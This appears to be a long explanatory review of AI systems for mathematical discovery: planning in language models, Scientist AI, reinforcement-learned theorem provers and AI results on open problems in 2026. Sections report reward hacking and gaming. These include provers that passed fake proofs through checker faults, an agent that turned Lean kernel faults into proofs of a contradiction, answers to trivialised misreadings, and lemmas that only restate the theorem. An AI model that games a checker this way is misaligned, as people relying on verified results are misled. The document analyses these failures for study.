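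In a 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (patterns of internal activity) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

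To test whether the model used these features, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it. When they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green". Changing the same features at other words had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

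Three studies from 2026 tested for this kind of planning in models that anyone can download, and reached different conclusions about how common it is. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models and concluded that all of them plan, including some with only a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). When they changed a model's internal state at the end of a couplet's first line, it switched to a different rhyme. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line must have been leading toward that rhyme.

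Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to prepare for it. In one test, models completed "Someone who handles financial records is", which requires choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, the largest usually got this right and the smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. When writing rhyming couplets, the models chose a rhyme in advance but showed little sign of building the line toward it.

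Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that the largest model in each of three families had information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used it there. When they replaced its internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, it switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The same change had almost no effect on the other models, which looked back at the last word of the first line when they needed the rhyme. This may explain part of the disagreement, because Maar and colleagues intervened wherever the effect was largest. That could be at the last word of the first line, where an intervention would also affect a model that only looks back at that word.

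The rhyme in these experiments was on average about eight tokens away, so they show only short plans. None of them involved mathematics. They still refute the idea that a system trained to predict the next word can compute only one word ahead. Newer models may plan more than these experiments suggest. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in next-word training, a model that fails to prepare for a word is still given the correct text to continue from. Under reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning.

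The main objection to using myopic training for discovery is that someone has to score each step, and a score good enough to guide a long proof must already reflect how that step will help later.

### Imitating mathematicians

A model that continues mathematical writing doesn't need a goal of its own, because it only has to produce what a mathematician would probably write next. It may still produce text aimed at proving a theorem, because mathematicians write such text. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary.

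A model trained to imitate can go beyond any one of its sources by combining them. A model trained on both number theory and nuclear physics might have found the formula shared by the two fields, as Montgomery and Dyson did in conversation. Imitation can also be paired with a separate method for choosing what to keep. For example, a model can generate thousands of proof attempts and use the proof checker Lean to find one that works. PatternBoost relied on a local search to improve the graphs its imitating network produced.

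Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who had criticized Soares's post on long tasks, argues that imitation alone can't reproduce the way mathematicians learn. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines a language-model-style network trained to imitate another program as that program learns a video game over a million rounds of practice. The network's weights (its learned parameters) are then fixed, and it has to predict what the program would do next. Byrnes expects it to copy the program's play at any level covered in its training. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the process of learning it.

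His main example is a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject to read without further training. Byrnes predicts that the model could not extend the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them, and each of these ideas takes several steps to grasp. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it outputs a word, and it then has to make sense of the textbooks again for the next word. A student's brain changes as she studies, so she would find the textbooks easier each week.

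One commenter replied that the model can write notes. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so its first layer can use a conclusion from its last layer when processing the next word. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit the way it reads, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in so few steps. The commenter still thought such a text might exist for a future model. He added that automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because the important concepts already exist.

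Another commenter pointed to a 2026 method from Sakana AI that converts a document directly into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes didn't think this was the kind of learning he meant. He expects someone to build a system that keeps learning, but says it would be running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one. His conclusion therefore applies only to models whose weights stay fixed. Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment.

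### Explaining without acting

Yoshua Bengio thinks imitation is not safe enough, because a model that copies people may also copy their deception and desire to preserve themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to understand its data without pursuing goals in the world.

A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to give the probability of any answer to a question. A theory is more probable if it is short and fits the data, and each extra bit of length halves its initial probability. The system treats a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, which leaves open whether it is true. An imitator of mathematicians from the 1820s might repeat Cauchy's flawed proof, whereas a Scientist AI should be able to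 predict that Cauchy would believe the proof, even though it gives the proof a low probability of being correct.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to keep intelligence and limit the other two. Training changes only the system's parameters, to fit a fixed dataset, so the system can't raise its score by changing the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

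An accurate predictor could still influence events, because people may act on its predictions. To avoid this, users can ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The problem is smaller in mathematics, since no prediction can make a conjecture true, but predicting that someone will prove it within a year might encourage people to try.

A system that only answers questions doesn't run experiments, but people can use its answers to choose them. The usual measure of an experiment's value is how much it should reduce uncertainty:

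expected gain = H(T) − E[H(T | result)]

Here H(T) is the current uncertainty, in bits, about which theory is right, and the last term is the average uncertainty remaining after the result. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment yields one bit of information when they predict different results and none when they predict the same result.

Bengio and colleagues argue that predictions can guide experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent. But a person or program still has to list the possible experiments, compare their scores and carry out the best one. The whole system therefore selects actions by their predicted consequences, even though the predictor doesn't. The goal of learning about the world comes from the people or program using the predictor, and the horizon is one experiment unless they plan several. Bengio and colleagues recognize the risk that the highest-scoring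 plan might involve tampering with the source of the data, and they would exclude such plans from the options.

Choosing lemmas brings some goal-directed search into the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues want to give the predictor extra time on hard questions to generate explanations, arguments and proofs. They suggest training it to find short explanations that most reduce its uncertainty about the answer. For a question about a theorem, this amounts to looking for useful lemmas. The search would have a goal within mathematics and would stop when the predictor finished with the question. Such a goal is much less worrying than one about the world, but it means that a system with no goals about the world can still search toward a particular result.

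Bengio and Malkin's *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) focuses more on discovering theorems than on proving given ones. It proposes that a good body of theorems is a short summary of many provable statements. The theorems should take little space to write down, and many other statements should be provable from them in a few steps. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the first n whole numbers replaces an endless list of separate additions.

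Like Schmidhuber's compression progress, this standard favors unifying ideas. But most provable statements are worthless, so a theorem might be close to a vast number of them and still be useless to mathematicians. Someone therefore has to decide which statements count.

The 2026 results concern safety. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from a team led by Bengio, argues formally that a predictor trained to approximate the correct probabilities can predict what agents will do without choosing its answers to achieve a goal. But the guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an agent. An outside program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, the predictor estimates their consequences, and safety rules determine whether each action goes ahead. No one has yet tested how much a Scientist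 AI could discover.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes gives a more general account of what all these designs would need in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). The title refers to the fear that AI abilities will suddenly extend to new areas while good behavior does not. He observes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. He says this happens because they generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those, with no fixed limit.

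| Design | What generates ideas | What selects them | What accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | A list of trading programs | Profit from bets | The traders' wealth and the proved theorems |
| Myopic training | The model's possible next steps | An immediate score | Changes to the model while training lasts |
| Imitation | Continuations of human writing | Likeness to that writing | Nothing after training, unless new work enters the data |
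| Scientist AI | Possible theories | Simplicity and fit to the data | Nothing between questions, unless someone adds to the data |

Evolution has all three ingredients in Byrnes's argument but no goal, so the argument does not imply that discovery needs a planner. The argument is a stronger objection to systems that stop learning. It conflicts with a safety measure in Scientist AI, which is designed to keep no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues write that feeding the system's answers and new observations back into later questions could turn it into an agent. In mathematics, people could feed back only proved lemmas, which would reveal little about the world, but they would still have to decide which lemmas were worth keeping.

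Byrnes thinks selection is the hard part. Evolution selects by trial and error, which works only when an enormous number of attempts can fail. Mathematicians built their subject without proof assistants, which he attributes to their "discernment", a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together. The proof assistant Lean can replace discernment only for checking proofs.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose views Byrnes was answering, thinks the requirement is easier to meet. If a system can judge its own outputs better than it can produce them, it can generate many, score them and train on the best. Byrnes agrees that this is part of the explanation, but adds that mathematicians' judgment also improves with practice, without anyone giving them the right answers.

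He also considers the objection that human discernment isn't very good, since fields without a clear outside test, such as moral philosophy, have made little progress. He thinks this is partly true but greatly overstated. Mathematics is his best counterexample, but it is imperfect because mathematicians could always check one another's proofs and calculations, so they never relied on discernment alone. Discernment also misled some of them, including Saccheri when he rejected hyperbolic geometry.

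A third reply is that language models already have discernment, because they can often tell whether an idea makes sense and notice their own mistakes. Byrnes doesn't deny this, but says the judgments don't last. A person who finds an error can discard the belief for good, and later textbooks leave it out. When he wrote in 2025, a model could keep such a correction only until its context window (the text it can take into account at once) ran out, unless developers retrained it. He also wrote that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. That claim is now out of date, as he warned it might soon be.

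A harness can supply part of what was missing by saving each lemma that Lean accepts and giving it back to the model days later, so proved results accumulate even though the model's weights stay the same. Byrnes's doubt about new concepts remains, because the model may be unable to use a definition saved in a file. The linear algebra experiment would test this directly.

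## Proof search trained by reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2026

While some researchers looked for discovery without goals, others trained provers to reach an explicit goal, a proof that the checker accepts. McCune tuned EQP by hand between runs, but these newer provers learn from their own attempts.

### The training loop

Most of these provers combine a policy, a value function, a tree search and a proof assistant. The policy, usually a language model, reads what remains to be proved and suggests next steps. The value function, which some papers call a critic, estimates how promising a position is. The search uses both to decide where to look next, and the proof assistant carries out each step or rejects it. Training then repeats this cycle:

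1. Take a batch of statements and search for a proof of each.
2. Keep the proofs that the proof assistant accepts.
3. Train the policy to imitate the steps in those proofs, and train the value function to predict how the search turned out from each position.
4. Start again with the improved networks.

Researchers call this expert iteration, after a 2017 paper by Thomas Anthony and colleagues. It can take a lot of computation. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU days to train one prover this way.

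Keeping only the accepted proofs is selection, but each attempt also involves planning, because the program examines where possible steps lead before choosing any. As in Otter's search, a bad step only wastes time.

A prover needs just one step that works at each position, but if that step splits the problem into parts, the prover has to prove every part. For example, proving by induction on k that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k requires proving both that n + 0 ≤ m + 0 and that n + k ≤ m + k implies n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) multiply a critic's estimates of the chances of proving each part. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, induction gets a value of 0.45.

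The search can't simply follow the highest value, because early estimates are often wrong. A common rule chooses the step with the highest score, where the score is

average value so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability the policy assigns to the step, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the step, and c sets how much the search explores. With c = 1 and N = 100, a step with P = 0.2 gets a bonus of 1 after one try and about 0.04 after 50 tries.

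Earlier learned provers had only parts of this loop. According to Lample and colleagues, TacticToe searched a tree but ranked steps by predefined features, and Holophrasm used neural networks but trained them only once, on existing proofs. OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, used a language model to write the steps, and its developers retrained it on proofs it had found.

HyperTree Proof Search, developed at Meta, updated its networks continuously while the searches ran. With a policy trained only on human proofs, it proved 65.4% of a set of theorems held out from that training, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f. It then practiced on the same theorems without seeing human proofs of them, and eventually proved 82.6%. On theorems it had never practiced on, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 72.4%. In a smaller experiment, a model without this practice leveled off at 66% as attempts increased, while one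 that learned from its searches passed 74% with the same number of attempts.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the loop on a much larger scale. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as based on AlphaZero. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing 80 million formal statements, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. Even a faulty translation could be useful practice, because it was still a definite statement to prove or disprove.

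In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt this design with open tools. They report that a program called the matchmaker chooses which statements to practice on. After a few attempts at each, it gives less weight to statements that the prover keeps proving or has never proved, so most of the effort goes to those it proves only some of the time.

The reward is minus the depth of the proof, which is the length of its longest branch. A single chain of 20 steps scores −20. If one step splits the problem into two parts that take 10 steps each, the score is −11, although the proof contains 21 steps. The reward therefore favors breaking a problem into independent lemmas, without anyone specifying which lemmas.

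For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained at run time. It generated millions of variants of the problem, trained on them with the same loop, and kept retrying the original. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute reported that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had given examples of such variants in an interview, including restricting the statement to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit.

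AlphaProof pursued a fixed target for days, but it did not work out which variants of the problem would lead to a solution. Engineers had decided in advance that it should respond to a hard problem by practicing on similar ones, and the variants it proved changed its networks. The goal was in the training signal and the run-time search, people chose the problem, and the target concerned only mathematics.

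At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. People translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

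### Rewards that come later

The horizon over which such a prover acts depends on how much its training discounts delayed rewards. Suppose it must choose between an easy step that gives a reward of 0.5 now and a lemma that gives a reward of 1 after 10 steps. With discount factor γ, the lemma is worth γ¹⁰ at the time of the choice.

| γ | Value of the lemma now | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Easy step |
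| 0.9 | 0.35 | Easy step |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | Lemma |

The choice changes at γ ≈ 0.933. A prover with γ = 0 will never start on the lemma, however much the lemma pays.

Now suppose that γ = 0.99 and the program looks only one step ahead. It compares

immediate reward + γ × value of the next position

The easy step gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to no further reward, so its total is 0.5. The first of the ten steps toward the lemma gives no reward, but the position after it is nine steps from a reward of 1, and an accurate value function assigns that position 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. The total for this step is 0.99 × 0.914 ≈ 0.90, so the program starts on the lemma. It chooses the step with the larger long-term reward without representing any of the nine steps that follow. If the value function had wrongly assigned that position 0.4, the program would have taken the easy step.

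The distinction between myopic and planning systems is not sharp, because a prover can act toward a distant result without tree search if its policy stores information about later steps. Expert iteration trains the policy on every step of a successful proof, so the policy becomes more likely to introduce a lemma if the proof succeeds ten steps later.

Experiments that removed the value function suggest that the policy provides much of this foresight. When Lample and colleagues trained their prover without a value function, its success rate fell from 68.6% to 64.8% on one set of theorems and from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of mathematical identities. *REAP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) reports a smaller effect in an open prover modeled on AlphaProof. Its value function estimates how many steps remain, and the search converts this estimate into a score of 0.99^steps. The prover solved 195 of 244 competition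 problems with the value function and 193 with every value set to zero, though its proofs were about 6% longer in the second case. The values were set to zero only in the final run, so the policy still benefited from earlier training in which the value function guided the search.

Increasing the search per attempt from 512 rounds to 8,192 also helped only slightly, with the same prover solving 195 of these problems instead of 188. Training had a much larger effect, raising the success rate from 62.3% to 79.9%. After training, the prover relied more on intermediate claims and less on repeated small adjustments, which Wang and colleagues interpret as better use of lemmas.

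However, its proofs also became shorter because the reward counted each command as one step, so the model learned to pack several operations into a single command. On 151 problems the prover could solve both before and after this training, the average proof went from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the typical command's length and running time both more than tripled. A prover's measured horizon can therefore shrink without the proof becoming any easier.

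### Provers that set their own problems

Expert iteration runs out of useful exercises when a prover can solve all the easy statements and none of the hard ones. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a set containing 100 ordinary theorems and Goldbach's conjecture. No small improvement would bring a prover measurably closer to proving the conjecture, so training would stall once the prover had proved the 100 theorems. The paper proposes generating conjectures that the current prover can handle and that seem likely to help with the target.

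*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system with no target theorem. It starts from the axioms of a subject and a randomly initialized language model that has not been trained on any human mathematics. Grammatical rules limit the model to well-formed statements. The model proposes 200 conjectures, tries to prove them with a tree search, and labels the hardest tenth of the proofs "hard". It then trains on the results and tries to generate more hard conjectures, and what counts as hard changes as the prover improves.

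At the start of training, the prover could prove only 10% to 20% of the conjectures, so Poesia and colleagues also used failed searches as training data. A failed search often proves other statements along the way, and the system relabels these as if they had been the goal. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 might find a proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Without relabeling, Minimo gradually shifted toward easy conjectures.

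Over five rounds, the longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in propositional logic, and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. Minimo also got better at theorems from a logic textbook and an educational game about arithmetic, although it had not trained on either. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

Minimo is open-ended because nobody gives it a final problem, and it scores each conjecture by how hard it is for the current prover. But its conjectures became longer, not deeper. In group theory, where e is the identity element, it progressed from e = e to statements such as "if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))". Poesia and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed library. Minimo never saves a theorem for later use or defines a new concept, so it has to prove everything from the axioms.

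*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts with a language model already trained on formal mathematics and uses it as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover then tries several times to prove it. *STP* trains the conjecturer on statements that the prover proves at least once but in at most a quarter of its attempts, provided that the proof uses the lemma. Other filters remove inelegant statements.

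Practice was much more productive in STP than in ordinary expert iteration. At one point in a comparison run with expert iteration, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, while STP's prover proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures. After about 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of a large collection of problems, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration.

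Dong and Ma wanted STP to keep improving indefinitely without new data, but their results don't establish that it can. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and its training can become unstable. Its human-written starting theorems also keep it close to mathematics that people already cared about. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats it as an open theoretical question when self-play can expand the set of theorems a prover can reach.

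The conjecturers in Minimo and STP are trained only to propose statements that the current prover can barely prove. This is enough to produce a useful series of exercises, but a barely provable statement may not lead to further results, and neither system has a way to favor lemmas that will be useful several rounds later.

### General models take over the search

By 2026 the strongest formal provers combined language models, Lean and often other tools. The Putnam competition is a difficult annual 12-problem contest for North American undergraduates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 2025 problems, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle, which combines tree search with informal reasoning, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad.

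In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) moved from competition problems to open ones with AlphaProof Nexus. They ran it on 353 formal statements of problems from Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences and a 1996 conjecture from Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti.

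Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions:

- The basic agent is a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a loop. It edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, leaving notes for the next round if it fails.
- A second agent can also ask AlphaProof to prove individual lemmas.
- A third keeps a shared population of unfinished proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs.
- The full agent has both additions.

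Lean gives no partial credit for unfinished proofs, so a cheaper language model compares the proofs in the population and ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The ranking serves as a rough value function without anyone having to define in advance what counts as progress toward the theorem.

One of the nine problems shows how the language model and AlphaProof divided the work. It concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is. The language model proposed that they do not, and outlined a proof with several unproved lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but the main lemma in ten minutes. The language model then split that lemma into smaller steps, which were to find powers of 3 and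 4 that are nearly equal and use them to show that the sums leave large gaps. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof proved the remaining parts in under three minutes.

People chose the problem, and the harness could keep it as the target for up to 3,000 rounds. The language model responded to a specific obstacle by choosing new lemmas meant to lead to the theorem, and AlphaProof then searched for a proof of each. AlphaProof's horizon was minutes, and the whole agent's was much longer. The system was clearly goal-directed, but its only goal was a proof, and its tools were for editing, checking and proving Lean statements.

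Most of the problems remained unsolved. In a sample of the failures, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this did not prevent it. In other cases it relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that problems needing extensive new theory are further out of reach than most of Erdős's problems.

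### Search, sampling and lemmas on equal budgets

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the nine solved problems to the other versions and compared the costs in dollars. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two problems, including the one about bases 3 and 4, but about twice as expensive on the others. The basic agent and the version that could call AlphaProof performed similarly on most problems. These figures exclude AlphaProof's own cost of roughly $60 per problem, but including it would not change the ranking by more than the margin of error.

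AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of the nine problems. The basic loop with smaller language models also solved none, so the loop was not enough without a strong model. In 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that a shallow system might prove a theorem beyond human reach by combining memorized patterns with very deep search. AlphaProof is the closest system here to what he described, and its failure is some evidence against the idea. The evidence is not conclusive, because the nine problems were chosen because the full agent had solved them, the sample was small, and a larger search might have done better.

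The result also matters for Ngo's hope of a powerful prover that knows nothing about the world. The most natural candidate would be a system trained only on formal proofs, but on these problems such a system did worse than a model trained on general text. The general model's actions can still be limited to mathematics, even though its knowledge extends beyond it.

Other comparisons hold the number of attempts constant instead of the compute. Dong and Ma compared STP, expert iteration, and sampling many proofs without further training, all starting from the same partly trained model. For the same number of generated proofs, STP solved the most problems. Writing conjectures took little extra compute because the system generated 64 proofs for each one.

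The benefit of lemma-based decomposition is harder to separate from the effect of a stronger model. Kripner and Straka cite BFS-Prover-V2, which searches for proofs one step at a time. Its success rate on a standard set of competition problems rose from 86.1% to 95.1% when its developers added a planner, but the planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general model. Seed-Prover, which uses a language model to write proofs with heavy feedback from Lean, reached 99.6%. Because these systems used very different amounts of compute, Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether tree search with small models can compete with large language models at equal compute. They think a combination of the two may be best.

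### Exploiting the checker

A prover trained to get proofs accepted may learn to get them accepted without proving the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three such cases among the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained with reinforcement learning. A fault in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let an unfinished proof appear to succeed without passing the kernel's normal check. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) analyzes another proof from the same model, which looked like an ordinary induction, with a base case and a concluding step, but lacked the difficult part.

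*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) identifies nine kinds of fake proof in the output of a prover that had learned to cheat. Its developers added a check that compares the structure of the submitted proof with the original problem, so that a prover can't pass by changing the problem.

Faults in the kernel are more serious, because every formal proof depends on it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that no reported fault had let the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, accept a false statement. Lean 4 is almost a complete rewrite, and in 2026 people using OpenAI's models found several such faults in its kernel. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different proofs of a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed these faults too. Independent checkers provide some protection, since programs written by different people are unlikely to share a fault.

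Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are too few to support "any", but they show that the provers were trained to produce proofs that a particular program would accept, which is not quite the same as producing valid proofs. As with Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic, cheating doesn't require an intention to deceive, because if one attempt in a million happens to trigger a fault, training will make similar attempts more common.

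The cases don't rule out deliberate exploitation either, because a system that understood the checker and looked for its weaknesses could produce the same fake proofs. OpenAI's agent shows that current models can find such weaknesses, but people had set it that task, so it is evidence of ability rather than of the model's own goals. A better test would be to fix a fault that a prover has learned to exploit and see what it does next. A prover with only a learned habit should keep submitting the old trick or go back to ordinary proofs, while one trying to get its proofs accepted by any means would start looking for another fault.

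## Open problems solved by AI in 2026

At the start of 2026, AI could solve a few minor open problems if people checked its work carefully. By the end of November it had solved a Millennium Prize problem and several other problems that specialists considered central. Some of these results came from asking one model a single question, and others from thousands of agents that people steered for days.

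### A loop that checks its own answers

Most of the provers described so far depended on Lean or another proof assistant. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, works in ordinary language instead. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe its three parts, all of which use a general language model:

1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A verifier looks for errors in it.
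3. A reviser tries to correct them.

The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a limit. The separate check helps because the model can recognize flaws that it overlooked while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model may overlook them because training rewarded it for bluffing, or because the long reasoning behind a wrong answer makes that answer look well supported.

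In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a website listed as open. It returned 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. Of the remaining 13, nine were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. The other four were new, though two settled only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none was enough for a research paper by itself.

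Aletheia searched for an answer that its verifier would accept, which is a mathematical goal but not quite the one people intended. The 50 misreadings resemble AlphaEvolve's tendency to exploit gaps in its scoring, and Feng and colleagues make a similar comparison.

Aletheia's loop was useful but not always necessary. Deep Think, which has the same underlying model but no such loop, solved 8 of the 13 problems, using about twice as much computing on each as Aletheia did.

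Aletheia did better on some questions from working mathematicians. It calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry with no human help beyond the question, using methods from a field that the people who asked did not know. In another project, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo asked it about networks that model two kinds of interacting particles. It gave them an overall strategy, and they worked out the rigorous proof. Aletheia's loop ran only as far as a single answer, but that answer could be a plan for people to carry out.

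### How much did people help?

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians tested AI on ten research problems that they had solved without publishing the answers. The test, called First Proof, did not allow people to help the AI. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems with limited human supervision. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

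According to the news site The Stack, OpenAI's model may have solved five of the First Proof problems, but researchers had prompted it during the work and had not kept clear records. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the model or the researchers responded to obstacles. OpenAI later said that it had a technique for getting similar results without this help, which it had tried on only one problem. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, by aichats, describes rules that require anyone who enters the public track to submit a full transcript and a record of the computing used.

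Hobbyists sometimes did by hand what Aletheia does automatically. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, would ask a chatbot for a proof, give it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until a proof looked right. He and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, solved an Erdős problem this way in January. The chatbot wrote or checked one proof at a time, while Price pursued the goal across conversations.

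### One question about unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with neighboring points one unit apart has nearly 2n such pairs, and some other grids do slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was a general one that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not singled out this problem.

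The model used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Within weeks, mathematicians had improved the result. Four of them also used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. OpenAI had not set out to contribute to that problem, so a search with one fixed target turned out to be useful elsewhere, as Rankin's method did when Deligne borrowed it.

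### Ten results in August

On August 1 OpenAI released ten more results from an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that there had been no progress on any of the main problems for at least ten years. These problems include how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and whether every group is "sofic", meaning roughly that finite permutations can approximate it. People then used the same model to write up the arguments, and the model translated them into Lean.

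OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, or about $200 each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read it as less than $2,000 for each problem. The successful searches were cheap in either case, but the figure excludes the cost of attempts on any problems the model failed to solve.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

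The Navier–Stokes result of September took a far larger effort. The equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, which smooths out the motion, and f is an outside force. The fluid can't be compressed. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time.

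If an outside force is allowed, one can write down almost any flow and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. It is hard to find a flow that develops a singularity while the force stays smooth, because the other terms in the equation have to become enormous and still nearly cancel.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed much of the strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined an infinite series of smooth flows into a single flow with a singularity, but the force this required was not smooth enough.

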